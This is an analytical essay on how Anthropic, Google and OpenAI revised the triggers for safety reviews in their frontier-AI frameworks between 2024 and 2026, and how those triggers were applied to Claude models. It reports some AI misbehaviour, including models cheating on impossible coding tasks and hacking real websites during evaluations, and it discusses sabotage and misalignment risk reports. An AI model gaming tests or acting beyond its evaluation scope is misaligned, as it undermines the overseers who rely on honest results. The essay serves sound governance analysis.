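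The April version also created two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models would reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They would also reach it if progress was at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation was plausibly a substantial reason for the difference. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, although the policy's own changelog mentioned "some substantive changes". One of them replaced the baseline, which had been the pace of progress between 2018 and 2024, with an estimate of how fast AI would be advancing in a world without AI researchers.

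Nobody can observe the new baseline, which is how fast AI would advance without AI's help. The baseline also meant that the threshold could be met even if AI was advancing no faster than before. If easy improvements were running out, progress without AI's help might slow from nine-fold to three-fold a year, and AI tools could then restore it to nine-fold. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, since a nine-fold gain is two three-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9), and the threshold would be met.

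Anthropic changed the definition again in July to exclude this case. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period, of at least three model generations, that the company has observed without significant AI contributions. The company reasoned that a steady overall rate is evidence that progress will stay steady, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, when each advance makes the next one faster. A smaller change also made the threshold harder to meet. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but in July this had to seem likely.

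The table applies the three definitions to three hypothetical years. It assumes that nine-fold growth was both the rate from 2018 to 2024 and the fastest extended rate before AI contributed significantly. It also assumes that AI research tools account for the whole difference between the first two columns.

| Growth without AI's help | Actual growth | February definition | April definition | July definition |
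|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 81× | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| 3× | 9× | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| 3× | 27× | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |

Anthropic's reason for the July change fits the second row well, but not the third. In the third row, AI has tripled the rate of progress and the field is advancing at one and a half times its previous fastest pace, but the threshold is still not met unless the models can also replace the company's researchers. Anthropic has acknowledged that the threshold is hard to define and suggested that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible.

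The July baseline will stay fixed only if Anthropic is strict about which years it counts, because AI tools began contributing to research gradually. If Anthropic counted a recent year in which AI tools had already sped up its work as one without "significant" contributions, the fastest past rate would rise, and so would the rate needed to reach the threshold. Measurement is also a problem, because estimates of annual algorithmic progress differ by far more than the gap between three-fold and nine-fold.

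OpenAI avoids part of this problem by naming a year. A model is Critical in AI self-improvement if it leads to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. That is a much higher bar than Anthropic's, since nine-fold annual growth sped up five times would be about 59,000-fold a year. But OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, which could happen before any such acceleration. Google's lower threshold for AI research requires progress to accelerate "substantially" because of AI, but gives no figure or year.

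## How developers have rewritten their triggers

Developers have removed most of the numbers from their review triggers since October 2024. Anthropic used a four-fold increase in effective compute until February 2026, when it replaced that figure with the word "significantly". Google and OpenAI dropped their numerical intervals in early 2025. The companies have also changed which earlier model they compare a new one with. When a model meets the trigger, Anthropic now publishes an analysis, where it used to run a round of tests.

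### Anthropic's four-fold rule and six-month clock

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, and the changelog lists no change to its trigger in the next two versions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff did a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown at least four-fold, or if six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could come due for assessment without being retrained.

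The six-month limit probably mattered more than the four-fold threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote that breaks Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth into factors of 4.2 for physical compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training. Version 2 measured effective compute on pretrained models and covered post-training only through the six-month limit, so growth toward the four-fold threshold was 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would need almost seven months to get four times ahead of the last model it assessed, so it would reach the six-month limit first. Only a developer moving faster than the 2018 to 2024 average would reach the four-fold threshold sooner.

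Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new concept and kept the option of replacing it with another metric "in a similar spirit". Under the trigger, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order extra assessments but had no power to waive one that was due.

In a comprehensive assessment, staff mapped the most likely ways for attackers to misuse a model, tested for the skills those attacks would need, tried to elicit as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how the results would change before the next round. They put the findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough from every threshold. To release it, they first had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If staff could not make the case that the model was far enough from every threshold, Anthropic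 would apply its ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed stronger ones.

Version 2 also turned an absolute threshold into a review trigger. The 2023 policy had called for stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would start testing for the ability to automate AI research and would aim to have tighter security nearly ready. A series of small releases cannot shift this trigger, because it is not measured against an earlier model.

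Under another rule, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, Anthropic would compare every model in training with that one. Once a new model matched it in effective compute, the company would pause training until the security was ready. This was a relative trigger with a fixed reference, and it led directly to a pause instead of a review. Version 3.0 has no equivalent rule.

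### A fixed reference for sabotage reports

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explain how it had reduced them. Because it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

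The reference point in this promise is fixed, so small advances add up until every new frontier model qualifies. This matters less for a written report than for a laboratory trial, because staff can reuse much of a report's analysis for the next model.

However, the promise covered only one type of risk, Anthropic decided what counted as "clearly exceeding", and a report did not by itself delay a release. The promise was also tied to a policy that Anthropic replaced two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report. The new version dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and the commitment to make a case for safety once a model crossed it, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether its models met this threshold.

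In exchange, the new policy made sabotage its own risk category, and every Risk Report must assess it for all of Anthropic's public models. This requirement covers more models than the Opus 4.5 promise did, including those no better than Opus 4.5. But the analysis is now due on a schedule, so a new model may have been on sale for months before the analysis covers it.

### Version 3.0: from testing to publishing

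Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the comprehensive assessment and the four-fold threshold. It still has a time-based trigger, which now requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

A relative trigger applies between Risk Reports. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model affects that report's analysis. This discussion can appear in the model's system card.

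The policy does not define "significantly". Under version 2, an outsider who learned that a model had five times the effective compute of the last one assessed could have concluded that an assessment was due. They could not conclude this from the same figure under version 3.0, because Anthropic decides and has not committed to any measure.

The choice of reference model was sound, however. Each Risk Report covers every model publicly available at the time, and the reference stays fixed until the next report. Small capability gains between reports therefore accumulate, as they did under the old rule.

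Version 3.0 also covered models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model it deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met this condition. This is an absolute trigger based on how Anthropic uses a model rather than on the model's scores.

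The trigger now has much weaker consequences. It calls for a discussion in a system card, which doesn't make release conditional on stronger safeguards as an assessment under version 2 could. The company still expects to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability tests, but the policy lets it decide which tests to run before a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now inform the board and the Trust promptly after approving a Risk Report, whereas under version 2 they had to share their findings before deployment.

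The new policy also covers fewer subjects. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and also cyber operations, which version 2 had listed as a capability under continuing assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation, but they suggest it may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe. A model whose only large advance was in hacking could still count as significantly more capable, but the resulting analysis would not have to focus on hacking.

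### Version 3.3: system cards join the reference

Anthropic changed the comparison again on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3. Its changelog records only that this version "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", meaning publications between Risk Reports. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, but it most likely dates from May because the changelog lists no change to this rule in July.

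Anthropic must now publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document, and it must concern chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. (High-stakes misalignment is the new name for the sabotage category.)

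The newer wording allows the reference point to advance with each system card. Suppose staff would consider a five-point gain on a capability index significant, and the best model in the last Risk Report scores 150. Anthropic then releases models scoring 153, 156 and 159, each with a system card that discusses its risks. Under version 3.0, the second and third models require a discussion because they score six and nine points above the best model in the report. Under the newer wording, none of the three requires a discussion because each scores only three points above the one before.

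The loss is smaller than this example suggests, because Anthropic can add a model to the reference only if it has published an analysis of that model's risks. If the second model's card contained no such analysis, Anthropic would have to compare the third model with the first, and a six-point gap would count as significant. Anthropic therefore cannot keep moving the reference forward by releasing models without a public risk analysis.

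However, a very thin analysis can move the reference forward, because the policy sets no minimum length, evidence or testing for a system card to count as public analysis. A card might conclude that a model poses little new risk because it closely resembles its predecessor, and the next card might repeat the argument. Both models' risks would then have been "publicly analyzed" in the ordinary sense of the words, although nobody had looked closely at either model.

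The list of risks creates another gap, because its items are joined by "or". Anthropic could analyse one model's potential for sabotage but not its biological risks. The next model might be only slightly more capable overall, but far better at biology than any model whose biological risks the company has analysed. Read literally, the rule would not require an analysis of the new model, because the earlier sabotage analysis already counts. Anthropic might well publish one anyway, but a rule that compared models separately for each risk would require it to.

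The rule for internal models changed as well. Anthropic now has to publish within 30 days only if a model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model for which it has analysed such risks. Weapons risks no longer trigger this deadline, and neither does the automatic category for large-scale autonomous research, although models in that category must still appear in the next Risk Report. The rule also compares models by risk, whereas the rule for public models compares them by capability. If a more capable internal model is monitored more closely, staff could conclude that the risk has not grown much, and the deadline would then not apply.

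Anthropic has not explained why it changed the reference, but it may have wanted to avoid duplication. Under version 3.0, once one release had moved well beyond the last Risk Report, every later release before the next report needed its own discussion, even if it was a cheaper copy of a model the company had just discussed. The change would save little work, though, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway and could have included the discussion there.

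### What the Risk Report restores

Risk Reports still cover public models that never trigger the comparison. For each model in scope, Anthropic must present test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining absolute risk, and discuss whether the model has crossed the relevant thresholds. This limits how far the reference can drift through system cards alone, though the wait for a Risk Report can be about seven months, based on the release dates discussed earlier.

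Anthropic added the 30-day allowance for the coverage date in July. It said that it expects Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and that staff could achieve this more easily if they did not have to include very recent changes at short notice. The allowance is reasonable for a document meant to remain useful for months, but it means a report can be a month out of date when it is published. A model that Anthropic releases and withdraws between two coverage dates need not appear in any report.

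Comparison can also return through the reports, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping. This makes sense for two versions of a model that differ only in speed. But if staff group a new model with an old one because the two seem alike, the new model's coverage again depends on a judgement of similarity. Requiring test results for each model limits this problem.

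For internal models, the policy uses a better reference point for deciding what a Risk Report must cover than for deciding when to publish early. A report must include an internal model if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in a prior Risk Report. System cards don't change this reference point, so small increases add up until a model must be included. The early-publication rule, by contrast, lets a short analysis reset the comparison.

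Anthropic announced in February that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy requires an overall assessment but not a figure. A figure would help with the cumulative problem, because readers could compare reports and see how much estimated risk had risen over a year. With descriptions alone, readers have to judge whether "low" means the same thing from one report to the next.

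The Risk Reports are open to more outside scrutiny than they were in February. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a report and has had to approve the reviewers. But staff access to the unredacted reports has narrowed. Version 3.0 gave them to all employees with regular clearance, while version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share them with at least 200 employees. The company attributed the change to sensitive information and its growing workforce. Other employees with regular clearance still get a version with minimal redactions.

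### Google's two conditions

Google's first framework set a six-fold interval between tests. Version 2, published in February 2025, gave no figure. Google said it would test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. Fast but steady progress is not exceptional, so detecting it depended on the regular tests, for which Google set no maximum interval.

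Version 3 of Google's framework, from September 2025, dealt more directly with successive versions of one model. Google would assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and a later version if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, has two conditions, and both must hold. First, the model's capabilities must have changed materially since the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, which examines whether a model has reached one of Google's Critical Capability Levels. Second, Google must believe the change could undermine its earlier justification for accepting the model's risks.

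This reference point is good because it stays the same when Google does not assess an update, so small improvements can add up to a material change.

The second condition is harder to apply. Suppose Google accepted a model's risks because the model could not guide a novice through making a pathogen. A later version that is much better at biology clearly threatens that justification. Now suppose the model could already give such help, and Google accepted the risk because its filters blocked almost every dangerous request. Even if the filters work just as well on the later version, each request that gets past them yields better help, and nobody knows how much better without a new assessment. Staff might still conclude that the justification stands because they expect the filters to work as well as before.

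The condition is therefore weakest for the most capable models, because their developers can no longer say that the model lacks the ability. It does allow Google to skip repeating a weapons assessment when a model has improved only at translation, but staff have to predict, before doing an assessment, whether its result would matter.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using doublings of effective compute as a trigger. The revised framework instead covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report, which describes the protections for a capability, already addressed the risks.

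OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally, which requires no comparison with an earlier model. They also include significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. A trigger based on training compute would miss these because the model itself has not changed. OpenAI also lists agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, even if it uses them only internally.

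For incremental updates and distilled models, the example is an "unexpectedly" significant increase in capability. This compares the result with what staff expected, so a large gain they had forecast would not fit the example, however far the new version is ahead of the old one. An organisation used to rapid progress would expect larger gains and so be surprised less often. The general rule reduces this problem because it covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, whether or not anyone predicted it.

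This general rule is less exposed to a chain of comparisons than a relative trigger, because OpenAI has to judge every deployment against the same threshold. But staff must decide what is plausible before they run the tests. If they decide by how similar the new model is to its predecessor, they can recreate the chain even though the framework doesn't mention it.

OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. The safety reviews it has described since then take place at fixed stages of development and do not require a reference model or an estimate of how much capability has grown. Whether an update to a model already on sale gets a review depends largely on which changes OpenAI treats as a new release.

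Naver still has a six-fold trigger, as Google once did. The table compares the successive rules at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Rule | Measure | Reference model | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Four-fold effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Staff apply the rule; the Responsible Scaling Officer can order more testing | Comprehensive assessment; stronger safeguards if staff cannot show enough distance from a threshold |
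| Anthropic, promise made with Opus 4.5 | "Clearly exceeding" its capabilities | Claude Opus 4.5, permanently | Anthropic | Sabotage risk report |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | Models in the latest Risk Report | Anthropic | Discussion of how the model affects that report |
| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4, from May 2026 | "Significantly more capable" | All models with publicly analysed risks, including in system cards | Anthropic | Analysis of the model's own risks |
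| Google 2, February 2025 | Regular tests, or an exceptional increase in capability | Earlier models | Google | Early-warning tests |
| Google 3, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Earlier version of the model | Google | Further risk assessment |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Material change that could also undermine the earlier justification | Last checkpoint with a critical capability assessment | Google | Further assessment |
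| OpenAI, April 2025 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | None for the general rule | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results | Capability testing and review |
| OpenAI, after August 2026 | Stage of development | None | OpenAI | Safety reviews before internal use and before release |

### Why Anthropic wanted looser wording

Anthropic gave two reasons in 2024 for no longer specifying its tests in advance. The first was that fixed tests might miss new risks or flag a model long before it was dangerous. The second was that its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical.

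By 2026 Anthropic had gone further, writing that AI was developing too fast for it to describe in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their models were safe, but acknowledged that developers may have very different views of what makes a good argument. In the long term, it proposes that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate.

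Another reason was the old policy's incentives. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee defending the new policy also wrote that the old one had "perverse effects" that could have grown as models became more capable.

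This argument also applies, to some extent, to review triggers. If "significantly more capable" leads only to a few extra pages in a system card, staff have little reason to resist the label. A trigger that can delay a release by a month puts much more pressure on whoever applies it. The old four-fold rule dealt with that pressure by leaving less to judgement. A vague trigger may therefore work tolerably well if its consequence is minor, but a minor consequence also gives the public less protection.

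### Objections to the 2024 wording

Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint about the word "routinely", described earlier, was partly that it made Anthropic's promise hard for outsiders to interpret. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he invited an Anthropic employee to state plainly that the company would do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. He worried less about Anthropic testing too seldom than about being unable to say exactly what it had committed to when he compared it with other developers.

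Another commenter thought the new wording solved a real problem by setting when testing must start. The 2023 rule seemed to require staff to finish each round of tests within three months of finishing the last, although nobody could know in advance how long a round would take. The commenter accepted that, because the new rule set only the start, Anthropic could not quite promise a finished assessment every six months. If a round started on time and took the month that version 2.2 considered ideal, results would arrive about seven months after the previous starting point.

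Stein-Perlman considered a six-month interval acceptable for the time being. He was more concerned about later, when models would be closer to being dangerous and progress would be faster. A company could then release a model based on tests of an earlier one from several months before. He would prefer tests of the final model before release, but recognised that these delay the release and give companies an incentive to rush. Anthropic had made a similar point about its three-month interval, and both accepted that testing more often can reduce the quality of the tests.

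In the same discussion, a critic from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, objected more broadly that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative ones, which would let it change the criteria as capabilities advanced. The critic had expected the policy to become more specific with experience. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new version was vaguer but doubted that the old one had been very precise, since its one numerical threshold for autonomy referred to tasks that another passage described as placeholders.

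He also changed his mind about how much detail a policy should contain. At first he criticised Anthropic for abandoning specific security measures. He later accepted that nobody yet knew which measures would be best, and that committing to particular ones could waste resources. He concluded that more general commitments would be better, but that strong versions of them would need outside auditors.

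An Anthropic employee knew of no third party that could carry out this kind of audit. A METR employee replied that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer. The METR employee added that getting developers to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that METR could take on lighter work, such as reviewing a testing protocol or placing an observer inside a company. Such an observer could check how staff applied a word like "notably" without repeating their tests.

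### Objections to the 2026 wording

Version 3.0 drew stronger reactions because it also removed the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

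Williams and Freund were less troubled, since they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also describe how the exceptions had grown. In 2023, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and this created a serious risk to the world. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and then use the exception, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

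Their main remaining objection is that Anthropic judges itself. It sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to remove from its public reports. The policy requires external review only in the narrow circumstances described earlier. The month after they updated their commentary, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review, which answers part of this criticism. But no outsider has to confirm that a new model falls short of the "significantly" threshold.

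In comments to TIME relayed by Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026), METR's director, Chris Painter, praised Anthropic's emphasis on transparent risk reporting and publicly verifiable plans, but warned that a more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect. The term refers to a frog that supposedly stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly. Engadget explains that once safety becomes a grey area, one rationalisation can follow another until a company does what it used to condemn.

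Painter's warning applies even more to the May 2026 wording than to the February version it addressed, because each system card can now make the latest model the new baseline.

Anthropic can reply that its Risk Reports still have to address fixed descriptions of dangerous capabilities, so a threshold that a model crosses gradually should still be reported. This makes it less likely that the crossing goes unnoticed, but does less to ensure that anyone acts on it. Williams and Freund expect that if Anthropic found the risk unacceptably high and justified deployment anyway, its report would not provoke the reaction that a pause would have. They suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. This would create a definite decision point with little extra work, provided that the level stayed fixed as models improved.

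## How the triggers were applied to released models

In a model's system card, Anthropic usually names the earlier model that staff compared it with and describes what they tested. This lets outsiders follow its comparisons from Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, to Claude Opus 5, in July 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025.

### Opus 4.1 falls below the trigger

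Anthropic (2025) ran a wide range of tests on Opus 4 under its safety policy before releasing it, and used those tests as the reference for Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concluded that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable". The model met neither condition of the trigger, so the policy required no further testing. Outsiders could check the six-month limit from the dates, but they could not check the four-fold limit on effective compute because Anthropic published no figure for it.

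Staff ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 anyway. They did not run trials with volunteers, bring in experts to probe the model, or ask government testers to examine it before release. Most results were close to those of Opus 4. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4. The warning level was 21, so two more gains of that size would have taken a model past it. Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks.

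Anthropic also reported no significant difference on any of the tests it used to rule out the next safety level. On one test, a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a margin of 0.09. If those margins are 95% intervals, the real gain could have been as large as 0.14, so the test could exclude a large improvement but not a moderate one.

While testing Opus 4.1, Anthropic also found an error in its earlier results for Opus 4. It had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, and it corrected the figure to 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, so under the original figure it would have appeared to cheat more than three times as often as Opus 4. An error in the other direction could have hidden a real change, which is a good reason to retest the reference model instead of relying on its old scores.

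The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, accepted the decision, arguing that there has to be some cut-off and that nobody wants a "4.0.1" to need a full round of testing. The decision looks sound, because Opus 4.1 was one step from a fully assessed model, kept the same safeguards, and showed no large gain in the tests. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), an analysis of sabotage risk based mainly on Opus 4, set conditions for extending its argument to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

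### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Opus 4.5 came out about six months after Opus 4. By then the time limit alone would have required a new comprehensive assessment, unless Anthropic had fully assessed another model in between. Anthropic (2025) presented Opus 4.5 as a frontier model with its own system card.

The next model, Opus 4.6, met a relative trigger. Because Anthropic treated it as exceeding Opus 4.5, the company wrote the sabotage report it had promised. Anthropic argued in the report that the model did not pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew on the unredacted report, some unpublished evidence, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

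Anthropic did not word even this simple promise consistently. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, it first described the promise as covering "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5, then corrected this to "all future frontier models". On its policy page, it wrote "clearly exceeding". All three versions led to the same result for Opus 4.6, but a cheap model slightly better than Opus 4.5 would need a report only under the first.

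### Mythos Preview becomes the reference

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. The company ran the full set of weapons evaluations on the model, including expert probing and trials with volunteers, and concluded that it did not reach the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be higher than for its earlier models, though still "very low".

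Anthropic could now compare later Opus models with a stronger model, Mythos Preview. On 28 May, it released Opus 4.8, its most capable generally available model at the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore used only automated tests for biological weapons and did no dedicated probing for chemical weapons. It also carried over its earlier conclusion on automated AI research without a new staff survey.

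Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests. In one, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none, which Anthropic attributed mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. In the other, a model has to predict how well RNA sequences will perform. Opus 4.8 was better over the whole set, so Anthropic added an analysis of the top 5%, which are the sequences a laboratory would make. Among those sequences, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was about zero for Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for Mythos Preview.

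Both explanations are plausible, but staff looked for them because the results contradicted the expected ranking, and they had less reason to search for grading errors in the tests that Mythos Preview won. The critical commentary *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the earlier verdict could apply to Opus 4.8 only if it was at most as capable as Mythos Preview in every relevant respect. That is the right standard, and Anthropic's evidence nearly meets it. On nine general life-science tests, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, tied on one and did better on one.

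The commentary also points out that Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under the old definition of the novel weapons threshold, and that a new definition took effect two days before Opus 4.8 came out. Anthropic called the change a clarification and believed its earlier arguments would still hold. They probably do, because Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview on the grounds that the model's scientific reasoning and strategic judgement were weak, and a model with those weaknesses could not replace a leading specialist either. Still, a verdict on one model under the old definition should not automatically apply to another model under the new one.

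Comparing models' capabilities also leaves out who can use them. Selected partners had access to Mythos Preview, while anyone could use Opus 4.8. Anthropic partly addressed this by also considering the harm a misaligned model could do by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

### Opus 5 catches up with its reference

In June, Anthropic introduced two more models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was for general use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report named in its title, notes that Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only. Both models served as references for Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July.

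Anthropic again wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model did not push the frontier, and again limited its weapons evaluations to automated tests. The comparison was much closer this time. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Opus 5's score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher on a virology exam and matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble.

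Anthropic relied on its experience with longer tasks, including a small protein-design experiment, to show that Mythos 5 was nevertheless the stronger model. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project and produce 30 designs for proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs and kept getting stuck checking its own work. In one run it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 designs, and in the other it delivered none.

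This is thin evidence. If the two models were equally good and one of the three runs happened to succeed, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Better instructions might also stop Opus 5 from checking its work endlessly, in which case the result would reflect poor elicitation. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run such experiments at scale. Yet it skipped trials with people on the grounds that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5, which the automated tests could not establish. A trial would have been most informative in a case like this.

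The choice of reference model also mattered in cybersecurity. One benchmark asks models to turn known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. Over the same number of attempts, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Opus 5 was therefore far ahead of the previous Opus but behind Mythos 5. Anthropic's safety policy no longer covers cyber operations, but the company still ran these tests, had the UK AI Security Institute run others, and gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5.

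### Fourteen months of Opus models

The table shows how scores on three AI research tasks rose across the whole line of models, assuming Anthropic kept the tests comparable from one card to the next.

| Task | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, hard version | 73× | 58× | 372× | 449× |
| Speeding up language model training | 3.0× | 2.8× | 51× | 69× |
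| Writing a compiler, harder tests passed | 9% | 7% | 70% | 81% |

The step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 was as small as Anthropic claimed. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 was still below the four-fold speed-up in model training that counts as expert level, but Opus 5 is far past it. Anthropic could have missed this sort of growth if it had kept exempting each model from testing because it resembled the one before. It kept running the tests, but Opus 5 beats the best human level on all but two tasks in the suite, so Anthropic no longer counts the suite as evidence that a model is below the threshold. It now decides mainly by whether the model seems able to replace its researchers in daily work and by how fast the company is progressing.

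Scores on some biology tests differ little between models whose general abilities differ a lot. On one long virology task, Opus 4.1 scored 0.86, Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and Opus 5 scored 0.80. A tie on this task is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally dangerous.

### What the Risk Reports reopened

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR had also found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic's conclusion therefore had weaker support than the company believed, though the criticism does not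 establish that Opus 4.6 was over the threshold.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the incidents included three cases in which models hacked real websites during an evaluation. Anthropic noticed them only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior staff argued on both sides before the company raised the rating.

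This is the clearest case of a later assessment finding more risk than an earlier one had assumed. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 each added no misalignment risk beyond what it had estimated for Mythos Preview. Those comparisons may all have been correct, but if the estimate for Mythos Preview was too low, the risk of every model judged against it was underestimated too. The new rating reflects incidents and greater uncertainty, so it is not evidence that a gain in capability went unnoticed in a comparison.

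Opus 5 also came out between reports. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report has a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic released Opus 5 nine days later with a rating of "very low", so for a while its newest Opus model had a lower published rating than the older models in the Risk Report.

The Next Web's headline refers to a problem with safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply its bioweapon classifiers to conversations with its contractors. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 during that period and described it as having the same protections as Opus 4. Comparing the two models' abilities could not have revealed that the classifiers left out contractors.

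### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

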